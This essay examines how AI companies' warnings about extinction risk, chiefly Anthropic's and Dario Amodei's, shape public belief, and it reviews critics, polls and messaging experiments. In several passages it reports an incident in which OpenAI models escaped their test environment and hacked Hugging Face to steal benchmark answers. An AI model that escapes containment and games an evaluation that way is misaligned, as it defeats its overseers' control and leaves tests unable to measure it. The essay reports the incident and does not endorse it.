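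A listing raises money, though, and a developer that thinks safety depends on its staying at the front needs a great deal of it. Anthropic would probably have gone public whether or not its leaders were worried about AI, so the listing is weak evidence of what Amodei believes about the danger. It may matter more for its effect on his promise to stop if he ever decides that nobody can build AI safely. He could find that promise harder to keep with public shareholders who expect growth.

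### Believing in the danger and accepting the building

The arithmetic above covers only beliefs about how dangerous AI is. Beliefs about what is acceptable for companies to do are separate. In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers agreed that the danger was grave but judged the company differently. Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". But Hubinger also thought that Anthropic was trying its best, and he did not resign.

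Coxon thinks people at Anthropic hold both beliefs because they understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", expecting every rival to behave less responsibly (Fortune, 2026). The beliefs are consistent, since "AI may kill everyone" implies "nobody should build it" only with further premises about how much risk is tolerable and what would happen if the careful people stopped. A member of the public who trusts someone like Hubinger could adopt both beliefs at once, like the senator imagined earlier.

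*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a post on a web forum, argues that companies have tended to warn about the dangers of AGI without explaining why they should build it anyway. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) If a company admits that its product could cause extinction and that it does not know how to control the product, the post argues, then building it looks like a bad idea unless the company has a special reason. One possible reason is that the world would be better off if this company built AGI first. Anthropic now gives that reason openly, so outsiders can at least argue with it.

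Some critics object to a company building a product that might kill them, even where its doing so would lower the estimated risk. They do not see why they should consent just because a worse company might otherwise have built it. Their objection is about rights, so a better estimate of the risk would not answer it.

Warnings can also make building seem less acceptable to some readers. Newport objected in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the companies were making "tools they explicitly describe as weapons" with disregard for public safety. Newport welcomed a call by the AI critic Gary Marcus to boycott the consumer products of Anthropic and OpenAI, and suggested that Congress might act next.

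### A respectable builder

People judge whether an activity is acceptable partly by who does it. Building frontier AI would be easier to condemn if everyone who did it dismissed the dangers. When scientists who talk openly about the risk of extinction run one of the leading companies, and thoughtful people compete to work there, building it can look like a serious job that somebody responsible has to do.

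Amodei encourages people to see building AI as acceptable when he describes Anthropic's course as "a middle way". He argues that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Explaining this position in November, he said he believes the chance of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models and on how societies govern them. It is not fixed, in his view, as people sometimes imagine when they think of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

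A listener who accepts this will want the most careful developer to be in front, and may stop asking whether anyone should be there. Amodei would say that this is the correct conclusion. He writes that in his "race to the top", Anthropic is meant to set an example of careful development, which competition for recruits and customers then pushes its rivals to follow. He distinguishes this from racing to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. But Anthropic's example also presents building AI as something a responsible company can do, so the better it behaves, the harder it becomes to argue that building AI is itself irresponsible, even when a less careful company does it.

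If Amodei is right about how small the risks can get, making it seem acceptable to build AI does little harm. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei "has to take this position" because his strategy would make no sense otherwise, but objects that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so no company could make the risk that small by being careful unless there were an international agreement.

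Karpf worries that Anthropic will gain respectability from the outside evaluators who are to work inside it. In September, Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic and a fifth of an employee's pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. If he is right, the evaluators would reassure the public without restraining Anthropic much. Amodei's November outline answers part of this objection, though not the problem of pay. It would legally require every frontier developer to have embedded evaluators and let the government block dangerous models.

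### "Someone will build it anyway"

In January Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for building powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once the transistor was invented. In his view, other companies would build it nearly as fast if one held back, and authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in democratic countries held back. He did not see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop. He saw a path only to "a slight moderation", in which democracies deny advanced chips to autocracies and use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

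Amodei claims both that a single company cannot stop AI by quitting and that the world could never agree to stop. Even people who want a halt accept the first claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are among the most pessimistic writers on AI. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that if OpenAI shut down, some other company or nation "would destroy the world in its stead". It adds that if Altman tried to close the company, OpenAI and Microsoft might well replace him. Yet it concludes that governments should halt the race everywhere and give the companies no veto. The first claim therefore supports joining the race only when combined with the second.

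Safety-minded critics dispute that claim. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, sides with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks the United States and China could verify and enforce a deal to slow down. Greenblatt does not expect the political will for one at present. One version that would be easy to check would have each side destroy a large share of its computing power. Lifland thinks the pause he wants would also show China that America is serious about negotiating. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

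Anthropic has a serious reply about enforcement. In its June post, as Futurism reported, it wrote that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Supporters of a halt would mostly monitor chips and datacenters, which are harder to hide. Whether that would be enough is a technical question that no real agreement has tested. Amodei was therefore much more confident than the evidence allowed when he used the word "untenable."

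Confidence that building is inevitable can help make it so. If enough officials think a halt is impossible, none of them will take the political risk of trying to arrange one. Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and the same could apply to the belief that building is inevitable. In September, Axios quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Nothing suggests that he got the idea from Amodei, and an American official would worry about China without an AI company's prompting. But when a developer known for its fear of AI agrees that stopping is unrealistic, Bessent's position looks less like a choice.

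Amodei has since weakened this claim. In January he called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but in September he asked for a slower pace and wrote that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Readers he had convinced in January would have had to change their minds again. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement employees signed in July, had already said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow AI deliberately, and asked the US government to support an effort to develop them. Describing the obstacle as missing tools that people could build makes continued acceleration seem less inevitable.

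Believing that AI is inevitable is different from approving of it. Someone may believe that no treaty will stop AI and still think that the people building it are behaving terribly. In November, Amodei called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. A listener who accepts only that a pause is infeasible may be resigned to frontier AI without thinking any better of the companies.

### The label "doomer"

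In the January essay, Amodei asks readers to avoid "doomerism", which he defines as both the belief that doom is inevitable and a habit of "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action that the evidence did not justify. He thinks they made a backlash inevitable. If readers come to see anyone who calls for a halt as a zealot, building carefully will seem like the moderate position.

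Mowshowitz approved of much of the essay but was angry about this part. He calls "doomerism" a slur and summarizes Amodei's central message as a warning that AI might kill everyone, followed by advice to be "careful not to take it too seriously". He thinks the essay treats two camps as equally extreme when the evidence is much stronger on one side. He links to a Twitter summary with 3 million views that presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. He also endorses Greenblatt's longer complaint about such labels. Some people who think the risk is very high are sensationalists, but that does not make the estimate unreasonable.

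A vague label can also let an author avoid answering anyone in particular. Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that Amodei paints critics as "crazy weirdos" while keeping "plausible deniability" by not saying which ones he means. Yudkowsky objects to how Amodei describes the pessimists' argument. Amodei wrote that they assume an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", and that real models have a wide range of humanlike motivations. Yudkowsky replied that pessimists talk about a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because it is easy to explain, and that one that wanted a hundred different things would be just as dangerous. "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything," he wrote. A reader who knew the pessimists only through Amodei might think their case for a halt rested on an elementary mistake.

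Stewart also accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had "sufficient evidence that we are not". In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger measures would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". The 2023 passage is about how Anthropic itself should behave, while the 2026 one is about what governments should impose on everybody. That makes the contrast less damning, since a company can reasonably hold itself to a stricter standard than it wants in law. But the public hears mostly about law, and in January it heard a frightened developer say that it was too early for strong measures.

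The "doomer" label soon spread well beyond people who want a halt. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026), published on Lawfare, endorsed Amodei's advice to avoid doomerism and said Congress had yet to take it, citing lawmakers who ask about the immediate disappearance of entire jobs. Amodei himself expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, so the label had come to cover a worry close to his own. The article also criticized state bills that would make companion chatbots remind users every hour that they are talking to an AI, and later looked forward to the end of "doomer-driven reactionary laws", although the reminders are not meant to prevent human extinction.

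In September Amodei wrote that Anthropic is itself accused of "doomerism", hype and regulatory capture when it tries to inform the public about risk. So he has an understandable reason to distinguish himself from people with wilder views, and he may be right that extreme language loses an audience. Mowshowitz himself thinks the 2023 letter calling for a pause was a mistake. But he blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by economic interests, and if he is right, milder language from the pessimists would not have prevented it.

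Mowshowitz also objects to the essay's term for AI systems turning against people, "autonomy risks", which he says "sounds very nice and civilized", unlike "everyone dies". The body of Amodei's essay is blunter and describes several ways an AI could decide to exterminate humanity. But readers who only skim the headings of the 38-page document will mostly see the milder term.

### Alarms that wear out

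Repeated warnings may become less persuasive when nothing terrible follows. In June 2026 the Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, responded to Anthropic's latest warning by recalling the 2023 pause letter. Three years later, it wrote, "humans are still around", and unemployment was only 4.3%. Mowshowitz, who is less sympathetic to this reaction, describes people acting as if "not having died yet meant it was all overblown".

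Survival so far is only very weak evidence against the warnings. If Hubinger's figure of roughly 10% over a decade is spread evenly over the years, the chance of getting through the first three is about 97%. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that Hubinger's figure was right, and otherwise expected no danger, should lower that 20% to about 19.5%. Even that drop is too large, because the 2023 warnings were about systems that did not exist yet. A listener who stops paying attention after three years without a catastrophe is reacting much more to the repeated warnings than to the evidence.

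Predictions with dates are easier to discredit. Amodei has suggested that a "country of geniuses" could arrive around 2027, though he said it might take considerably longer. Mowshowitz, who in January put the chance of it arriving by the end of 2027 at under 10%, worries that people will forget the caveat and remember only a failed prediction. If it hasn't arrived by then, people will have a somewhat better reason to discount Amodei's next warning.

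Imprecise reporting may also make people tired of calls for a pause. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* points out that in June, news outlets around the world reported that Anthropic wanted a pause, when the company had written only that it would be good for the world "to have the option". ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, calls this wording deliberately vague. The Internet Governance Project and Fudan University both read the post as a call for a pause. People who read it that way then saw Anthropic continue training models as before, and may have concluded that such calls are a ritual. When Amodei did ask the industry to slow down, in September, some of his audience would have thought they had already heard this request.

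Events can undo the acceptance that repeated warnings may create. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face gave people a concrete example of the risk beyond the essays about it, and a few more incidents like it could make old warnings seem prescient. The repetition would then help, because people would remember that the companies had warned them.

### What a builder can say

The main argument for warning from inside the industry is that some people will listen to a builder but not to an outsider. Mowshowitz thinks the January essay was for people who know the basics of AI, have not thought much about its dangers and are "willing to listen given the source". Frazier, who opposes much AI regulation, is an example of someone Amodei can reach. Frazier urges policymakers to consider Amodei's views, with some scepticism given his financial stake, because Amodei knows the technology and has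 led work on it for years. Frazier seems very unlikely to recommend Yudkowsky in the same way. But Frazier mostly concluded from the essay that policymakers should regulate less hastily, so people who listen to a builder may still not take in the warning.

The companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that anyone who has not founded a company that might destroy the world begins with "a large credibility advantage over the lab heads". It says policymakers should talk to independent researchers and give the heads of AI companies no sway. This advice is about whom officials should trust, while Anthropic's argument is about whom they do listen to, so both could be right. Builders also know things that outsiders cannot, such as how their unreleased models misbehave.

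How a builder speaks may matter as much as the access. Soares argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners pick up social cues very well, so they are more likely to "take it seriously too" when a speaker treats the threat as obvious than when the speaker seems ashamed of fearing it. He and other critics think a sincere leader of an AI company would say, as Amodei has not, that governments should shut down every developer, including the leader's own company, and that the leader keeps building only because others are allowed to.

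In the example, that statement would explain why a frightened company might keep building, so the building would not undermine the warning. Unlike the claim that AI is inevitable, it does not imply that a halt is hopeless. The company would also lose little of its lead, since the statement is a call for everyone to stop at once. A leader who repeated it often might still upset investors and recruits.

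Amodei has an honest reason not to endorse a pause, since he thinks one would be undesirable even if it were possible. His omission therefore shows what he thinks is permissible and doesn't cast doubt on his fear. But in January, Mowshowitz noted that Amodei did not even discuss building the capacity to slow down later, and guessed that Amodei felt unable to raise the subject in public. Amodei raised it in September, which is equally consistent with that guess and with his own account that new evidence had changed his mind.

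Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has come closer to what the critics want. Just before Amodei's September essay, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That limit applies to his own company as well as to others. But OpenAI's conduct also includes its lobbying. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember quoted by Axios, responded to the companies' new alarm by pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

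## Experiments on risk messages and on who delivers them

People who read that AI could wipe out humanity become slightly more inclined to believe it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found this in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They mainly wanted to test the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing.

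Researchers recruited 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, with a few lines of text. One group read about AI's threats to human existence, another about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group, the control, read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in tone.

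In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The third experiment found a similar rise of 0.25 points. These shifts are about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a 10-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 points was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses.

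The experiments gave little support to the complaint that warnings about existential risk distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, but the difference was just short of significance after correction. The third and largest experiment found no such drop, and in the first, the existential headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms. Participants thought AI was less likely to cause an existential disaster than present harms, whatever they had read.

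The question about capability was ambiguous. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and someone could think AI capable of killing everyone but very unlikely to do it. They noticed the problem and asked about likelihood separately in the later experiments, but the effects on existential risk reported in their article are for capability. Those effects are therefore slightly indirect evidence of a credibility effect.

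The control group had also been hearing AI warnings for months, since the extinction statement came out eight months before the first experiment. The results therefore measure the effect of five more headlines on people who had already heard such warnings. The experiments did not measure the total effect of the companies' warnings since 2023, which could be larger or smaller.

Longer reading can have a clearer effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views of it, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could change minds in one sitting, they also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms. One excerpt included a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear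 weapons. Afterward, the 97 people who passed a reading test had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing.

The evidence for the first of these changes was very strong. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning that their data were about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had an effect than if it had none. For safety testing, the Bayes factor was 37. A Bayes factor measures how strong the evidence is that opinions moved, and even a small shift can produce a huge one if nearly everyone makes it.

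The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is the closest of the three questions to catastrophic risk. For loss of control and for safety testing, the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the questions themselves could account for some of the change, or the lack of it. They also compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, not with a control group.

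### Extinction against other worries

A message can make people more worried without making them want to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, therefore asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. A typical respondent saw each message about three times.

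Of the six themes, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, and it came fourth even among 18- to 24-year-olds, who liked it better. Messages about weapons of mass destruction performed moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Such weapons could also cause a catastrophe, as an AI-designed plague would, so the poor result applies more to talk of extinction than to catastrophic risk as a whole.

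This method, which pollsters call maximum difference scaling, measures only how messages compare with each other. A respondent who found all 18 alarming still had to keep choosing some as the least compelling. Every respondent read messages, so the ranking cannot show whether the extinction messages made people more or less willing to act than reading no message would have. The ranking is compatible with the small rise in concern that Hoes and Gilardi found. With only three messages per theme, one poorly rated message could also lower a theme's average considerably. The mental health average was low largely because of a single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

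Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want more public pressure for AI regulation. They write that warnings of mortal danger moved them, so they had no obvious reason to hope that such warnings would fail to move other people. But they had already argued from earlier research that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, and they ran the test to validate that argument.

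Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why extinction is a hard subject. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The ranking does not test any of these reasons, and one case seems to count against the first. The 1983 television film *The Day After* showed mass death in the aftermath of a nuclear war, yet it helped to move public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima, and that many millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI should become more persuasive once people can point to a real event.

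### Replacing the executives with an incident

Focus groups held in the summer of 2026 give this idea weak support. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. In July, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, were warning about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

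By August, the full story of the Hugging Face attack had come out. OpenAI models had escaped from their test environment and, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark they were taking. Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with this story. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Dangers that the July groups had thought speculative now seemed real, and the new script worked with both conservatives and liberals.

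The design is too weak to show that the incident caused the difference. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the scripts, and it does not report the number of participants or any dial scores. The August script also added an admission that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received, with a claim that AI is dehumanizing. Either change could have made the rest of the script easier to believe.

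Engagious does not name the client who commissioned the groups, and no public record appears to identify one. The firm presents its main result as "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", and it tested an optimistic script as the opposing message. The client probably wanted stronger rules, though that is a guess. A client who wants a persuasive script has good reason to keep revising until one works, but this tends to make the final version look better than it would in a fresh test.

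Even so, this is the closest to a direct test of how the public responds to the chief executives' warnings, and the warnings failed with conservatives. A scientist might have failed too, because the August script replaced an argument from authority with a description of an attack, without offering a better messenger. Amodei's September essay also relied partly on this attack, so it may have persuaded some readers for the same reason.

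### Experts and volunteers

AI researchers are among the elites whose opinions could matter most, and short readings hardly move them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academic researchers. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of four passages. Three were a summary of fears about AI alignment by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, an older essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of several technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as the control, was a Wired article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

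The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after the reading, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned on average, but the shifts were not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, and answers before the reading had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale. With groups that small and answers that varied, comparing final answers between two passages would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more. Comparing each expert's answers before and after is more sensitive, but it could still easily have missed an effect as small as the quarter-point that Hoes and Gilardi found in the public.

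Some of the experts also had little room to become more concerned, since 77% agreed before reading anything that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Others disliked the passages, and one complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least worried, and suggests that some of their scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. That is possible, but worried people are also more likely to read about the subject, which would produce the same pattern.

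A survey at a public lecture found that beliefs shifted more among people new to the topic, though its design was much weaker. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered objections from the physics teacher Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded.

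The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. Respondents chose among seven ranges, so the median could only move from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

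The study had no control group, and the speaker was one of the two people who reported its results. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey that Kestin and Soares cite. About half of the 180 people who attended are missing from the results because they did not complete both surveys, and those who left early may have been the least convinced. Some of those who stayed may have raised their answers out of politeness, or because they had just heard the speaker argue for a high number.

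The newcomers started with about the same estimates as everyone else and moved furthest. If a similar pattern holds for company warnings, an essay by Amodei should have more effect on a legislator who has never thought about AI than on an AI researcher who made up their mind years ago. The Harvard survey does not show whether Amodei would be more or less persuasive than Soares with the same audience.

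### The same warning from different people

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether a chief executive, an independent scientist or a government official gives the same warning about AI. Field's passages had different authors, and experts liked Russell's best, but the passages also made different arguments, so we can't tell whether the experts were responding to Russell or to his argument. In *Messages, frames and messengers*, Ben Matthews, who works in communications for nonprofits, reported that he could find no organization that researches both messages and messengers on AI risk and also trains trusted messengers. *Common Signals*, his proposal on the funding website Manifund, sought up to $58,000 for a pilot with about 2,000 American adults. The pilot would usefully test messages and ask people whom they trust, but it would not test the same message from different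 speakers.

The closest experiment is about AI and energy use. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans after randomly assigning them to a control group or to one of four short texts. Two texts were about how AI could save energy in buildings, and two were warnings that AI could use as much electricity as a whole country. The texts in each pair had almost identical wording, but one credited the information to scientists and the other to a news article.

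On a scale from -100 to 100, the warning lowered people's rating of AI's effect on the environment by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. The good news raised the rating by 20 or 21 points, depending on the source. The source made a significant difference to only one of the outcomes the researchers measured, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Hafner and colleagues on home heating, which compared four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. There too, the content of the message mattered a good deal, but the messenger did not.

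Brodeur and colleagues did not test a source with an obvious stake in the message, so their results do not show that the public will take a warning from an AI company as it takes one from a scientist. The sources they did test, a scientist and a newspaper reporting on scientists, have about the same reasons to publish a warning about electricity, and neither sells electricity or AI, so a sensible listener should treat them alike. The mayoral candidate in the pollution experiment did have an obvious stake, and his apparent motives affected how persuasive he was.

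In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed Americans short arguments about policies such as geoengineering and drug imports, and varied the label identifying the author. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* gives the sample as 1,601 people. Readers told that an AI had written an argument were persuaded about as much as the others. But each argument quoted a named expert and cited two expert sources, so readers could rely on those and ignore the author. Amodei's essays also cite evidence, and readers may weigh it without thinking much about him. A television interview contains less evidence, so viewers have to rely more on the speaker.

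In *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI*, people trusted disaster warnings from the government more than those from an AI system, and they trusted warnings most when both sources agreed. When the two disagreed, people tended to follow the more severe warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. If the same is true of warnings about AI risk, a company's warning would be more persuasive when officials repeat it, and would still have some effect when they deny it.

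The finding about flood warnings may not apply well to an AI developer's warnings. People don't suspect an AI system that issues flood warnings of trying to raise money, as they might suspect a developer. Someone who heeds a false flood warning loses only an evening, so it makes sense to follow the more frightening source. Slowing down AI would be far more expensive, so people may not apply the same rule to it. Political loyalties could also matter more for AI warnings. Conservatives in the July focus groups rejected a warning that liberals found fairly convincing, as we might expect if listeners judge an AI executive partly by which political side he seems to be on.

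### From worry to support for action

The warning about electricity changed beliefs much more than opinions on policy. Brodeur and colleagues found that it lowered ratings of AI's environmental effect by 29 points when they combined the two sources, but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5, both on scales from -100 to 100. The control group's average support was 42, so most people still had room to increase their support.

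One reason for the gap is that a law is useful only if it works, however real the danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and that a proposed law has a 10% chance of preventing it. By those estimates, the law would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. A warning that doubled the person's estimate of the danger to 10% would raise that benefit to 1 point. Convincing the person that the law has a 50% chance of working would raise it to 2.5 points, even if their estimate of the danger stayed at 5%.

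Participants in the August focus groups had doubts of this kind. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or government to enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked Engagious, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A developer that describes a grave danger and then says that nobody can stop the technology could therefore increase fear while reducing support for action. A survey with questions only about regulation might show no change.

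People can also support regulation without fearing a catastrophe. Whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk, the July groups backed six policies, including federal testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, an emergency off switch and more say for citizens over data centers. Someone who wants more control over data centers because of the local electricity bill already has a reason to vote for that package, so a warning about extinction adds little.

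In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Jobs was still the top theme in the ranking, which is a reason to be careful about what people say would make them act. A recorded signature or a letter to a representative would be better evidence. Hoes and Gilardi invited participants in their first experiment to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the results are not in the main text of their article.

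The experiments provide even less evidence on whether warnings make building dangerous AI seem acceptable. Hou and colleagues came closest when they asked who is responsible for harms from AI, and the Doomsday packet did not change how much readers blamed developers. But the harms they asked about included a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. A reader could blame the chatbot's developer as much as before, yet have changed their mind about whether anyone should build a superintelligence. Field asked experts when, if ever, people should build AI that outperforms the best human scientists, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". That question would be a good measure of normalization, but it was not among the nine statements that experts rated both before and after their reading.

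### What remains a month later

Most of these studies measured beliefs within minutes of the message or, at Harvard, the same evening. The whole task in Hou and colleagues' experiment took 38 minutes on average. Someone who has just read about AI and nuclear weapons will still have that comparison in mind when asked whether AI is good for society. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, and a week later, other examples will come to mind first. Part of the shift may also not reflect a change of belief, because participants can often guess what a study is about, and some will give the answer they think the researchers want.

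Both Field and Brodeur et al. acknowledge that they did not test how long their effects last. If half of an effect disappeared every week, the 0.28-point rise in the first headline experiment would fall to about 0.02 points after four weeks, too small for any ordinary survey to detect.

Outside a study, though, people hear more than one warning. If someone read a similar set of headlines every week and each set had the same effect, the total rise would build up to about 0.56 points just after each reading, even with forgetting between readings. The true figure could be lower if people tire of hearing the same alarm or also hear officials and executives say it is false. It could be higher if their distrust of the source fades before the message does, as in the sleeper effect. Researchers cannot distinguish between these possibilities with a single reading and a single survey, so even the careful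 experiments leave open whether three years of company warnings have changed people's beliefs a lot or hardly at all.

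## Surveys of trust in AI executives and of their perceived motives

About half of Americans think AI executives believe their own warnings. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, starting the day after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 26% said leaders who talk of AI killing humanity are trying to make their products seem more powerful or important.

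Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) reported that 63% of respondents in the same poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. This included 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. Voters differed less by party than they do on many issues. Among those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump, although Trump has played down the danger.

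The 63% depends heavily on the word "moderate", which could mean a 5% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from about three months earlier, in which only 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Just 6% of those voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Some opinion may have shifted over the summer, but much of the gap probably arises because the earlier poll asked whether extinction was likely, while the later one asked whether there was a risk of it.

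Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded from the Politico results that people who doubt the executives' sincerity are "a loud minority" and that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". The first conclusion is fair, but the second does not follow. Someone can think Amodei is sincere but wrong, much as readers in the pollution experiment judged the environmentalists' lawyer sincere but found him less persuasive. Someone can also think the warnings are marketing and still fear AI. The totals don't show how many of the people who chose "marketing" dismiss the danger.

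### What the 26% depends on

The two motives in the Politico question are compatible, since an executive may be frightened of AI and also notice that saying so impresses investors. About a quarter of respondents chose neither motive. If respondents could not answer "both", some who suspected a mixture will have picked whichever motive seemed larger.

People were far more cynical about the companies' policy proposals. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults why AI companies had proposed regulations for their own industry. Only 9% said the companies mainly wanted to protect the public, while 43% said they mainly wanted to benefit themselves. Another 15% thought the two motives were equal, and 33% were not sure.

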